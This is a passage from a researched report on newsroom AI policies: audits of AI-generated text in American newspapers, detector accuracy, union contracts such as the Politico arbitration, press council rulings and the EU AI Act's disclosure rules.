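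The Journal and Ars differed largely in what each thought had gone wrong. Fisher regarded the quotations as false and therefore indefensible. Gigot saw nothing false in Druckenmiller's column, because Druckenmiller stood by the argument. Editors who share the critics' objection are likely to tighten the rules after a scandal, while those who reject it may defend the practice.

A scandal need not slow a company's use of AI. Arena Group later renamed itself Paradium.AI and went "all in" on the technology. In November 2026 it announced heavy third-quarter losses, according to *The Company That Published Fake Journalists in Sports Illustrated is Collapsing Dramatically* (Dupré, 2026). The losses do not show that AI caused the company's decline, and the move to AI changed its business strategy, not its editorial rules. But that move is hard to reconcile with the idea that embarrassment over AI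 makes publishers cautious.

There is much less evidence that products loosen rules. AP is the clearest dated example, but AI models improved greatly during the same three years, so better tools could explain its new list as well as product plans could. New products can also add restrictions, such as AP's requirement for a note under its AI translations. The Journal's coding guidelines may similarly limit something staff can already do without any rule.

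Newsrooms could make the reasons for revisions easier to trace by keeping a public record of each one. The Wall Street Journal already puts a "last updated" date on every version of its guidelines. If it added a line explaining what changed and why, reporters could tell whether a new permission was based on tests of a better tool or was added only because a newly launched product needed it.

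## How often the rules are followed

Scandals involve only the breaches that somebody caught, so they can't show how often newsrooms follow their AI rules. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which flagged 9.1 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated. Many newsrooms permit some use of AI, so a flagged article is not necessarily a breach. The study mainly measures how much AI text newspapers publish, but it also includes a smaller check of some of that text against the newspapers' own rules.

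### The newspaper audit

The researchers started with a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept those they could reach that had an active feed of new articles. About twice a week between 15 June and 15 September 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each. Pangram labelled each article human-written, AI-generated or mixed, where "mixed" means that some segments looked human-written and others AI-generated. It labelled 5.2 percent of the articles AI-generated and 3.9 percent mixed. Together, these two groups contained about 17,000 articles, and only about 4 percent of the 34,608 writers had written any of them.

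At papers with a circulation above 100,000, Pangram flagged 1.7 percent of articles, compared with 9.3 percent at smaller papers. The circulation figures cover only about half of the articles and are mostly print sales from around 2019. The gap is also smaller when every newspaper counts equally, with an average of 8.5 percent for the smaller papers and 5 percent for the 24 larger ones, and medians of 2.9 and 1.8 percent. A typical small paper therefore publishes little AI text, and a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the difference.

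The share of articles that Pangram flagged varied widely by owner. It was 18.3 percent at papers owned by Boone Newsmedia and 13.4 percent at those of Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, but below 2 percent at four other owners, including the large chain Lee Enterprises. Advance's figure includes 74 percent of its weather reports, some of which carry a note about AI. Management decides whether to automate a chain's weather coverage, so those articles are not cases of reporters ignoring a rule.

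Pangram flagged 31 percent of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, compared with 8 percent of English ones. Papers' use of AI to translate articles that people wrote probably does not explain the gap. When the researchers had an AI model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, translation made Pangram less likely, on average, to flag an article.

The audit also followed ten reporters, nearly all veterans, who had at least three flagged articles in the summer of 2025. Almost none of their work before ChatGPT was flagged, but the share reached 40 percent in 2025, and 90 percent for the most prolific reporter. The researchers chose these reporters because of their flagged articles, so the figures don't represent reporters in general. None of the ten told readers about using AI. The researchers emailed those with a public address to ask about it, and nobody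 replied.

### Opinion pages

From June to September 2025, the AI-text detector Pangram flagged about 4.5 percent of opinion pieces in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.7 percent of their news articles. The gap was widest at the Post (5.5 against 0.6 percent) and narrowest at the Times (2.9 against 1.8 percent). In a larger set of 44,803 opinion pieces from the same papers, the flagged share rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025.

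Most writers with at least one flagged piece were occasional contributors, not full-time journalists. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while several veteran columnists had rates below 0.5 percent. This fits the experience of editors who have strict rules for staff but see little of how outsiders write.

It is harder to say how many of these pieces broke a rule. The Times did not send its freelancers a detailed email about AI until May 2026, and the Journal has not published AI guidelines for contributors. So a senator who used a chatbot to tidy a column in 2025 may not have broken any rule they had been told about.

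### Missing rules and broken rules

The researchers picked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, each from a different newspaper. They checked each article for a disclosure of AI use and looked on the newspaper's website for an AI policy.

| Public AI policy | Newspapers | Articles that disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 91 | 0 |
| AI allowed, with disclosure | 7 | 5 |
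| AI prohibited | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 5 |

Of the 95 articles without a disclosure, 91 came from newspapers with no public policy. Only four seem to have broken a published rule. Missing or unpublished rules were therefore a much more common problem in this sample than violations.

The two newspapers that prohibited AI were the New York Post and the Michigan Daily, a student paper. Under the Daily's policy, editors can fire anyone who uses generative AI to produce content, a more explicit penalty than most professional newsrooms have published. The detector Pangram still flagged an article in the Daily. This doesn't prove that staff broke the rule, because the detector can be wrong and papers also publish work by outsiders.

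The five disclosures all came from newspapers whose policies required them. They are limited evidence that rules work, because all five appeared on environmental reports such as weather forecasts and air quality alerts. A publisher can attach a standard note to every automated forecast without any reporter having to remember it. Getting a reporter to admit that a chatbot drafted a story about the school board is much harder.

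The table cannot provide a compliance rate either, because the researchers sampled only flagged articles. A newspaper that banned AI and enforced the ban would probably never appear. A newspaper marked "none found" may still have had rules, because some newsrooms keep theirs internal. The number of public policies also depends on the search. Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?*, a summary of the audit on the company's website, counts three newspapers with disclosure policies instead of seven.

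### Factual errors in flagged articles

Nearly all AI policies require someone to check AI output, and the audit offers indirect evidence on whether this happens. The researchers reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and found factual errors in 41.

The following errors were easy to check, and none became a well-known scandal. The LA Sentinel reported that 52 percent of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the figure was 19 percent. The Advocate-Messenger, a Kentucky newspaper, wrote in a history of itself that it printed five days a week, when it printed two. Most of the quotations in a Suncoast News story about a county board did not match the meeting transcript.

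Chance cannot explain a gap this large. With 100 articles in each group, the true difference is probably between 25 and 47 percentage points. But AI may not be responsible for all of it. AI text was more common at some small papers, which may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes. Reviewers who knew which articles were labeled as AI-generated might also have checked those more closely. A stronger test would compare AI-generated and human-written articles on the same topics from the same newspapers, with the labels hidden from reviewers.

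The review probably missed some errors too, because a researcher who was not at the event can catch a wrong percentage but not a misdescribed conversation.

### How many flags are false?

Pangram employees co-wrote the audit, which depends on the company's AI detector. One of them, Bradley Emi, also wrote the blog post that is the source of the audit's main accuracy figure, *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (2025). The post reports that Pangram wrongly flags 0.001 percent of human-written news articles, according to the company's internal tests. If that rate is right, only about two of the audit's 17,000 flags would be false.

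Other evidence suggests a higher rate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), who had no financial ties to the companies, tested Pangram and three other detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested a newer version of Pangram on web pages from a control period, when almost any flag would be a mistake. The audit's opinion pieces from 2022 provide another test, because ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year.

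| Evidence | Share wrongly flagged | Expected false flags in 186,507 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Emi's internal tests on news | 0.001% | 2 |
| Control-period web pages (2 of 20,100) | 0.01% | 19 |
| Jabarian and Imas, on news | 0.08% | 149 |
| The audit's 2022 opinion pieces (5 of 4,344) | 0.12% | 215 |
| A pessimistic assumption | 1% | 1,865 |

The calculation multiplies each rate by the total number of articles, which slightly overstates the false flags because some of the articles were AI-generated. The 2022 opinion pieces match the audit most closely because they are newspaper writing and went through the same process. Jabarian and Imas used only 300 human-written news articles, too few to rule out an error rate of around 1 percent. They also set each detector's threshold to suit the test material, which makes the results look better. Even at a 1 percent error rate, about nine in ten of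 the audit's flags would be correct, and the overall share would fall only from 9.1 to about 8 percent.

False positives make up a larger share of flags where AI text is rare. At the three national newspapers, Pangram flagged about 72 of 10,129 news articles. If it wrongly flagged news articles at the same rate as the 2022 opinion pieces, about 12 of those flags would be false, or one in six.

They matter even more to an editor judging a single submission. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 articles sent to a newspaper are AI-generated and a detector catches all ten. Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero, a competing detector, wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written news articles. At that rate, the detector would also flag about ten human-written articles, so about half of its flags would be wrong. At Pangram's rate of 0.08 percent, it would wrongly flag about one. The free detector in their test,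 RoBERTa, wrongly flagged 78 percent of human-written news articles, which makes it useless for this purpose.

Pangram has a known weakness with formulaic writing, and Emi advises against using it on template-based text. Weather reports had the highest rate of any topic in the audit, at about 28 percent, but they made up less than 1 percent of all articles, so removing them would barely change the total.

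### AI text that detectors miss

Detectors also miss some AI text, so the audit may understate its use. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages, and all three caught nearly everything that AI models wrote from a simple prompt. The researchers then gave the models five samples of an author's work and asked them to imitate the style. Pangram missed 10 percent of these imitations, GPTZero 11 percent and Originality.ai 18 percent. The test did not include news, but a reporter could easily use the same method with their own old stories.

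The audit's comparison with GPTZero suggests that real newspaper articles are harder to classify than test material. The researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human-written. The two detectors agreed on 98 percent of those labelled human-written but only 78 percent of those labelled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues suggest that the detectors treat mixed text differently, but that can't fully explain the gap, because they counted GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI. GPTZero must therefore have labelled 108 of the 500 articles in the AI-generated group fully human.

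Both detectors catch almost all text that a model writes entirely from a simple prompt. But newspaper articles may contain AI text that a reporter has revised, or human text that AI has polished. The detectors' disagreement makes any precise figure for AI text in newspapers less certain than the low false-positive rates suggest, though it doesn't show which detector was right.

### What "mixed" can mean

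Pangram labeled about 43 percent of the flagged articles in the audit "mixed", along with 86 percent of the flagged opinion pieces from the summer of 2025. Errors are more likely with the "mixed" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged very few essays as AI-generated, but had a much higher error rate when "mixed" also counted as AI use. If the audit had counted only fully AI-generated articles, its overall figure would be 5.2 percent. The figures for the national papers would fall to about 0.6 percent of opinion pieces and 0.1 percent of news articles, though the ratio between them would hardly change.

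Even a correct "mixed" label does not show how the writer used AI. A reporter may have written a full draft and asked a chatbot to improve a few paragraphs, or may have had the chatbot write a draft from an outline and then rewritten parts of it. The New York Times lets staff use AI for suggested edits but not for drafting, so it would permit only the first use, while the Financial Times would forbid both.

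A long AI-written quotation could also give an article a "mixed" label even if the reporter didn't use AI. The researchers ran longer quotations through Pangram separately and found 1,376 articles with at least one that looked AI-generated. In about 970 of these, the rest of the article looked human-written. Most likely, officials and companies used AI to write their statements, which reporters then quoted accurately.

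In two controversial columns from 2026, AI-detection scores corresponded only loosely to the writers' own accounts. According to Tobitt, the AI detector Pangram rated Ricardo Hausmann's column in the Financial Times 79 percent AI, although he said he had used AI only to condense his own draft. It rated Stanley Druckenmiller's column in the Wall Street Journal 100 percent AI, but he denied that AI had written the whole column and said he had rejected some of its suggestions. Both accounts may be true, because the detector responds to the wording of the final text, and a tool that shortens a draft can replace most of its sentences without adding any ideas.

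In the trials described in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram also put identical sentences in different categories when the text around them changed. It rated a published article 93 percent human, although the article openly attributed many passages to ChatGPT. These few selected examples don't provide an error rate, but they suggest that an editor should not treat a highlighted sentence as proof that AI wrote it.

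### Later audits

AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026) reported in June that the researchers had added articles up to 12 June 2026 and rescored the collection with a newer version of Pangram. It gave no new overall share for newspapers, so the 9.1 percent figure still describes the summer of 2025. Models and newsroom habits have changed a good deal since then.

*From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), a separate audit of three Turkish news outlets, used a detector its researchers had trained themselves. They sampled 300 articles a year from 2023 to 2026 and estimated that AI had rewritten or revised about 2.5 percent of them. The pro-government outlet had the highest share and the pro-opposition outlet the lowest. A detector that wrongly flagged even 2 percent of human-written articles could have produced most of this result, so the study is weak evidence that Turkish newsrooms use less AI than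 American ones.

Estimates for the web as a whole are sometimes much higher. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the marketing firm Graphite that about half of new English-language articles are mainly AI-generated. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* found signs of AI authorship on 9 percent of websites in a sample that included old pages. Neither figure applies to newspapers, since Graphite's sample covered articles and lists from all over the web. They are also not independent checks on the audit's method, because all these estimates rely on Pangram in some way, according to Search Engine Journal.

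### What journalists report

Unlike detectors, surveys can show what journalists use AI for and whether they know of a rule. Russell and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Damian Radcliffe for the Thomson Reuters Foundation of more than 200 journalists in over 70 countries, focused on the Global South and emerging economies. More than half used AI to edit their work, and about a third used it to generate text.

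This is very probably the survey of 221 journalists in which, according to CNTI, about 80 percent said their newsroom had no AI policy. If so, at most about 20 percent had a policy, and even if all of them edited with AI, at least another 30 percent of the journalists were doing so in newsrooms without one. As in the American disclosure check, the main problem was the lack of rules, since most of these journalists had no AI policy to break.

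The survey also helps explain why detector results can differ so much from journalists' own accounts of AI use. Many of the tasks journalists report, such as transcribing or searching documents, leave no AI-written text in the article, so Pangram would probably label the article human-written.

Surveys can undercount rule-breaking because journalists may not admit to using AI in ways their employer forbids. Managers often can't check either, as most respondents to Press Gazette's survey said. A more useful survey would be anonymous and ask journalists which tasks they had used AI for in the past week, then whether they thought their newsroom's policy allowed each one. Comparing their answers with the policy would distinguish those who knowingly broke a rule from those who had misunderstood it or never seen it.

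### Who notices

Tobitt's running list of AI mistakes for Press Gazette gives some idea of how breaches become public. It had 33 entries on 13 October 2026. The table sorts them by who noticed the problem and whether the outlet already had a rule on AI, using only information from the list.

| Who noticed | Entries | Broke an existing rule | Rule allowed it, or no rule covered it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
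| Other news organisations | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Readers and social media users | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside experts and companies | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| People whose name or work was misused | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The outlet's own editors or staff | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Not stated | 14 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 33 | 9 | 3 | 21 |

Outsiders noticed 16 of the 19 problems for which the list records who noticed them. The outlets' own people noticed the other three, including the fake columnist at the Mississippi Free Press, whom they noticed only after publication. The list doesn't credit an outlet's own editors with noticing any of the nine clear breaches of an existing rule, but for six of those it doesn't record who did.

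Other coverage fills some of the gaps. A journalist at a rival newspaper questioned the experts in Berlingske's article. The New York Times and Mediahuis both had relevant rules before they published their false quotations, and adding these two cases would raise the number of broken rules from nine to 11. In about a third of the entries, an outsider deceived the newsroom, for example with a false identity, so a rule about how staff use AI would have made little difference.

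Press Gazette's list favours breaches discovered by outsiders, so it is not a random sample. It includes Press Gazette's own investigations, but it can't include a false quotation that an editor quietly deleted before publication. Newsrooms may catch far more breaches than they miss. To find out, they would have to record and publish the number of problems that editors stop as well as the number that reach readers.

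## Union contracts, press councils and law

A newsroom can usually rewrite its own AI policy whenever it likes, and an outsider who discovers a breach can do little more than publicise it. A union contract, a press council or a law can make a rule harder to ignore. They differ in who has the right to complain and what remedy follows.

| Source of the rule | Who may complain | Who decides | Usual remedy |
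|---|---|---|---|
| Union contract | The union | An arbitrator, if talks fail | An order to the employer or a negotiated settlement |
| Press council code | Any reader, in most accuracy cases | The council's complaints committee | A published ruling against the outlet |
| EU AI Act | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | A national authority, subject to the courts | An order to comply or a fine |

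### What union contracts require

American employers must bargain with a recognised union over pay and working conditions, and the resulting contract binds both sides. More than two dozen newsroom contracts now address AI, according to the NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. Their AI clauses mainly cover notice, human oversight and jobs.

A notice clause gives staff a chance to object before a tool goes into use. Under a contract that Columbia Journalism Review described in early 2025, ABC News must notify its union before introducing AI systems, negotiate over their effects and meet the union twice a year to discuss them. The same article cites Mike Ananny and Jake Karr's study of union statements and contracts, which found that staff wanted to help write the rules and distrusted managers who made decisions about AI in private.

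Oversight clauses vary in strength. The contract at Ziff Davis, a publisher of technology and games sites, does not restrict which tasks AI may do, but it requires people with editing duties to direct the creation of any AI content and review the result, as Nieman Lab reported in 2024. At the New Republic, staff may use generative AI as "a complementary tool in editorial work" but not as the primary tool for creating that work.

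Union contracts vary in how well they protect jobs from generative AI. ABC News promised not to lay off current employees because of generative AI, but it could still leave a post empty when someone retires and give the work to software. The New Republic's contract also bars the company from filling vacancies with AI. Other contracts allow job losses but provide for transfers, retraining or higher severance pay.

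A few contract clauses go further than the newsroom policies alongside them. Ziff Davis must label anything that AI helped to "create, curate, or modify, in whole or in part" in publications that carry union members' bylines. Read literally, the clause covers an article in which AI corrected a comma. Hardly any newsroom policy would require a label for that.

In June 2026, journalists at five McClatchy newspapers in Washington and Idaho ratified a contract that prohibits using AI to replace them, reduce their hours, or do their work without direct oversight from union journalists, according to The Stand's *Workers at five PNW newspapers ratify contract* (2026). The contract also bans mandatory production quotas in performance reviews. That ban could improve accuracy as much as the AI clauses, because a reporter with a daily quota has a reason to rush fact-checking.

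### Clauses that management can change

A contract is a weak safeguard if it merely refers to a policy that the employer can rewrite, because the union can then enforce only the latest version. In 2024, Gannett sent a draft clause to the union at the Democrat & Chronicle, a newspaper in Rochester, New York. It stated that AI "may be used to generate news content", whereas an earlier draft had ruled out using AI as a replacement. According to Digiday, the new draft made AI use subject to Gannett's ethics policy but let the company modify that policy "from time to time".

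ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, agreed to firmer terms in its 2026 union contract. It must maintain an AI policy that commits to transparency and human involvement, and staff will sit on an AI committee, according to the NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition*. Management can presumably still revise the details, but it can't abolish the policy or drop those two commitments. The union had also wanted a ban on layoffs caused by AI, but its summary of the deal doesn't list one. Instead, anyone laid off gets priority for job openings for 14 months.

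Even a ban on layoffs may not prevent staff cuts. The News Media Guild, which represents journalists at AP and at the Guardian's American operation, has contract language implying that AI must not displace staff. Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* reports that more than 120 AP staff received buyout offers as the agency announced a shift towards AI and video. Buyouts are voluntary, so a clause against displacement would probably not prevent them.

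The New York Times newsroom union is bargaining over its next contract, and its leaders have told management that the paper's AI standards are too vague. The NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times* lists AI among the union's five priorities. The Times's technology staff already have a contract, won after an eight-day strike, but on generative AI it only creates a committee to discuss the effects.

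### The Politico arbitration

The best test of these clauses so far came at Politico, a political news company owned by the German publisher Axel Springer. In 2024, its American journalists and those at E&E News, its energy and environment title, ratified their first union contract. The contract required Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

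Politico then introduced two products without notice. The first, Live Summaries, generated running coverage of the August 2024 Democratic National Convention and that autumn's vice-presidential debate. The summaries appeared unedited near the top of the homepage. One used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. The company removed the errors without following its normal corrections procedure, according to the NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025).

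Politico developed the second product, Report Builder, with a company called Capitol AI and released it to subscribers of its professional service in March 2025. It generated 500-word policy reports with headlines and citations to articles by named Politico journalists. Some reports treated *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law. Others invented lobbying causes for groups that did not exist. The citations gave reporters a personal stake in the dispute, because readers could associate their names with claims they had never made.

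The union, the PEN Guild, filed its first grievance in August 2024. Management did not resolve the complaints, so they went to binding arbitration. The arbitrator held a hearing in July 2025 and ruled on 26 November. According to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had broken the contract with both products because it had neither notified the union nor provided human oversight. He wrote that AI, "as used in these instances", could not yet rival the accuracy and reliability of human work.

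Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision and would honour the contract. They also wrote that "we do not plan on being left behind" (quoted in Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*).

The two sides spent the following months negotiating a remedy. Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. This went beyond the contract, which would have allowed either product if Politico had given notice, bargained and assigned an editor to check the output.

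Most of the public detail about the award comes from the union, which has an interest in calling it a landmark. But the company accepted the ruling and withdrew both products, so there is little doubt about the main findings. The claim that the award sets a precedent for the whole industry is weaker, because an arbitration award binds only the parties to that contract. Other arbitrators may still find its reasoning persuasive.

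The clause on ethical standards held AI to the company's existing stylebook, editing practice and corrections policy. It let the union enforce these against management, which normally enforces them against reporters. The word "newsgathering" could have excluded both products, which repackaged information for publication, but the arbitrator still applied the requirement of human oversight to them. A union drafting such a clause today would do better to cover publication explicitly.

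Arbitration took fifteen months from the first grievance to the ruling, and by then the summaries of the 2024 convention were long out of date. Readers also had no part in the process, so a subscriber who received a false report about abortion law could complain to Politico but could not invoke the union contract.

### Who has no such contract

About one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, and another 41 percent said they would join one if they could, according to a Pew survey cited by Columbia Journalism Review. Journalists without a union contract have little to enforce. The legal duty to bargain also depends on enforcement by a federal labour board, which could not issue decisions in early 2025 because President Trump's dismissal of a member had left it without a quorum. An arbitrator can rule on an existing contract without the board, so a clause already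 in force is more dependable than the right to bargain for one.

Contracts also fall behind the tools. Tony Winton of the News Media Guild told the Reuters Institute that negotiating over AI was "like nailing Jell-O to the wall", because the technology changes as soon as the parties agree. At three McClatchy papers, including the Sacramento Bee, unions filed grievances over the company's tool for rewriting finished stories. They objected to McClatchy using it to publish work under reporters' bylines without their consent, a problem that a clause about layoffs would not address.

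Unions elsewhere have different powers. The main Italian journalists' union called two days of strikes after publishers refused to accept basic rules on AI. A federation of five Greek unions adopted its own code of ethics in 2025 and is discussing it with media owners. In the Philippines, the national union is mostly limited to recommending policies and issuing statements, and many newsrooms have no union of their own. The American model therefore depends on labour law and union membership, and newsrooms elsewhere cannot simply copy its clauses.

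### Press council rulings

A press council can act on a complaint from a reader who has no contract with the publisher. The German Press Council, or Presserat, and Britain's Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) both apply their ordinary codes to AI. In September 2024 the German council added a sentence to its code making publishers responsible for all editorial content, including artificially generated content. Presserat's *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (2024) explains that the council saw no need for a duty to label AI text. IPSO takes the same view of responsibility in Steigenberger's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*. The Conseil de presse du Québec instead has specific rules for AI, which require labelling and require a human to exercise editorial control over all AI-generated content before the public sees it.

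The German council applied its code to confirmed AI content in March 2026. Business Insider's German site had published a first-person account of working from home with a small child, but the named author was AI. In Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026), the council found serious breaches of the duties to be truthful and to take care. It also found a serious breach of the duty to correct errors, even though the editors had deleted the article. It issued a reprimand, its strongest sanction.

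The German article has the same subject as an essay about remote work and parenthood that Business Insider's American site ran under the invented byline Margaux Blanchard. It may therefore have been a version of that essay, in which case an outsider had probably deceived the editors. Under the council's code, the editors would be responsible whether or not they had been deceived.

In the British case, a similar suspicion of AI authorship proved wrong. In May 2025 the Telegraph published an article about a couple who earned £345,000 a year but could no longer afford five holidays because of private school fees. Ian Fraser, a freelance journalist who had not worked on the article, could find no trace of the couple and noticed that the family photographs were stock images from 2012 and 2014. Many people assumed that AI had written the article, but Press Gazette established that a journalist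 had written it after a telephone interview arranged by a public relations firm, and that the interviewee had apparently given a false name.

In *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026), IPSO upheld Fraser's complaint about accuracy and made the Telegraph publish the ruling, which was issued in March 2026. The Telegraph had declined, on grounds of confidentiality, to explain how the story came to be published. IPSO could still rule because it was judging the accuracy of the article, which didn't depend on who or what had caused the error. A council enforcing a rule on the use of AI would have struggled, since only the newsroom knew which tools the reporter had used.

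General accuracy codes are easier to enforce than AI rules, but they cover less. For example, an accurate article that a chatbot wrote under a real reporter's name would break many newsroom policies, yet IPSO might have no inaccuracy to rule on unless it considered the byline misleading.

Press councils can also rule on material that a newsroom did not produce. At the same March meetings, the German council reprimanded the magazine TV Digital for disguised advertising in a health section. The editors replied that another part of their company had produced the pages, but the council held them responsible. The same reasoning would apply to a syndicated reading list full of invented books.

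The sanctions are mild. The German council has no power to impose fines. Of the 136 complaints it dealt with that month, 19 ended in reprimands and 32 in a lesser form of censure. The Berliner Zeitung left a false story about Afghan evacuees uncorrected online even after the council forwarded a complaint about it. Membership is a further limit in Britain, where the Guardian and the Financial Times do not belong to IPSO and handle complaints through their own systems.

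The Business Insider reprimand is useful to compare with the Politico award because Axel Springer owns both outlets. At Politico, the union had to prove a breach of contract and waited more than a year, but it got two products shut down. In the Business Insider case, the press council responded to a single article with a public reprimand, which damages a reputation but does not oblige the company to change how it uses AI.

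### Professional codes

Codes written by professional associations have even less force. The 2026 draft of a new code of ethics from the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, is still voluntary. The society's existing code states that it is not legally enforceable and could not be under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American journalists do not need a licence, so the society cannot stop anyone from working as a journalist.

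The *Modelrichtlijn AI in de Journalistiek*, a model guideline from the Dutch journalists' union NVJ, is meant as a minimum standard. However, a news organisation's own rules take precedence over it, so a newsroom that finds the minimum too strict can adopt weaker rules. The guideline is most useful to freelancers and small newsrooms without rules of their own.

A voluntary code can become binding if an employer and a union write it into a contract. Politico's ethical standards gained legal force this way, and another newsroom could do the same with a professional association's code.

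### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act regulates some uses of AI by deployers such as newsrooms. According to Hartung's *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen*, it has been in force since 2 August 2026 and is meant to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. The Act can also apply to organisations based outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems.

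For text, a newsroom has to answer four questions:

1. Did it use AI to generate or manipulate the text?
2. Did it publish the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest?
3. Did the text go through human review or editorial control?
4. Does a person or a company hold editorial responsibility for publishing it?

The newsroom must disclose that the text is artificial if the first two answers are yes, unless the last two are also yes. There is another exemption for uses that the law authorises in criminal investigations, but it will seldom concern a newsroom. The disclosure must be clear and must reach readers no later than when they first see the text, so a general policy page elsewhere on the site would not be enough.

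The rule for images, audio and video is stricter. A deployer must disclose a deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered material that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Review by an editor does not remove this duty, so a broadcaster that cloned a presenter's voice for a bulletin would still have to tell listeners. Satirical and artistic works need only a notice that does not spoil the work. The duty falls on whoever used the AI system, so it probably would not have covered the newspapers that republished someone else's altered picture of Thai policemen.

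Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority their country has designated to enforce the Act. Fines for breaking the disclosure rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

### How internal review became a legal condition

The text exemption attaches legal consequences to a check that newsrooms used to define for themselves. An AI-drafted article needs no label under the Act if a journalist reviews it and the publisher takes responsibility for it. Without that review, publishing the article unlabelled is unlawful, so a journalist who skips it can break the newsroom's policy and also expose the publisher to a fine.

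The table applies the rule to some earlier cases to show where the line might fall. It is not a list of violations, because most of the cases predate August 2026 and some happened outside the EU.

| AI text | Review or editorial control | Would it need a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Politico's Live Summaries | None | Yes |
| The fact box in Politiken that nobody had checked | None | Yes |
| Ventures Media's magazine articles | Claimed, but the company removed the claim | Probably |
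| A Cleveland.com story that a reporter and an editor had reviewed | Both | No |
| The McClatchy article that conflated several women's accounts | Reporters reviewed it and missed the error | Probably not |

The main weakness, shown in the last row, is that the exemption depends on whether someone reviewed the text, and even a bad review may count. The Act does not define "human review", so reading the text for sense might qualify just as checking every fact against a source would.

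"Editorial control" is an even looser term. The exemption covers content that "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control", which suggests that something must have been done to the particular text. That makes it hard for a publisher to argue that it is always exempt because it controls everything on its website. On this reading, having an editor-in-chief would satisfy the condition about responsibility, but not the one about review.

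A publisher that claims the exemption will need evidence that it qualifies. The European Commission's first draft of a voluntary code of practice, published in December 2025, would have had publishers record who held editorial responsibility and when they approved the text. Publishers that don't sign the code would still need similar records to answer a complaint. Reuters's plan to have journalists log each use of AI would produce much of this evidence. A publisher would have almost none if it only promised "human oversight" on a policy page.

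The exemption also gives publishers a commercial reason to review AI text, because labels can reduce readers' trust and reviewed text doesn't need one. This is good if the review is thorough. But a quick skim is cheapest and might bring the same legal benefit, so the law could encourage the kind of review that misses invented quotations.

This arrangement does little for readers who want to know where a text came from. Under the Act, a carefully edited newspaper could publish only AI-drafted articles and label none of them. Its own policy might still require labels, and most newsroom policies call for disclosure. The law therefore requires less disclosure than many newsrooms require of themselves, though its standard for review is firmer.

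### New York and China

As introduced in New York in February 2026, the bill known as the NY FAIR News Act would require news organisations to label content that generative AI had substantially created and to have an employee with editorial control review it before publication. Organisations would also have to tell staff how they use AI, protect confidential sources from AI systems and accept limits on cutting jobs because of the technology. Several of these provisions are typical of union contracts, and the bill would extend them to journalists who have no union.

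The New York bill would require publishers of AI text to both label and review it, whereas EU law lets them choose one or the other. Readers would learn more under the New York bill, but the requirement itself would be publishers' only legal reason to review their work, because a review would not exempt them from labeling.

China's rules focus on the origin of content. Since September 2025, AI service providers have had to add visible labels to synthetic text, images, audio and video, and to put hidden markers in the files. Online platforms must check for those markers and warn users about suspected AI content. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. Unlike the European rules, China's have no exemption for text that a human editor has reviewed.

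Labelling has a practical advantage, because a platform can check a file for a marker but cannot see whether an editor compared a draft with its sources. However, the Cyberspace Administration of China, one of the bodies that issued the labelling rules, also licenses online news services and polices what they publish, so the rules give censors another reason to remove an article.

### The press-freedom objection

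China's example helps explain why many journalists oppose state rules on AI in newsrooms even when they support the same rules in a company policy. An official who wants to know whether a newspaper properly reviewed an article may ask for drafts, notes and messages between editors, which can reveal confidential sources. A government could also investigate only the newspapers that are hostile to it. Prajod and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that source protection and press freedom are hard to reconcile with outside audits.

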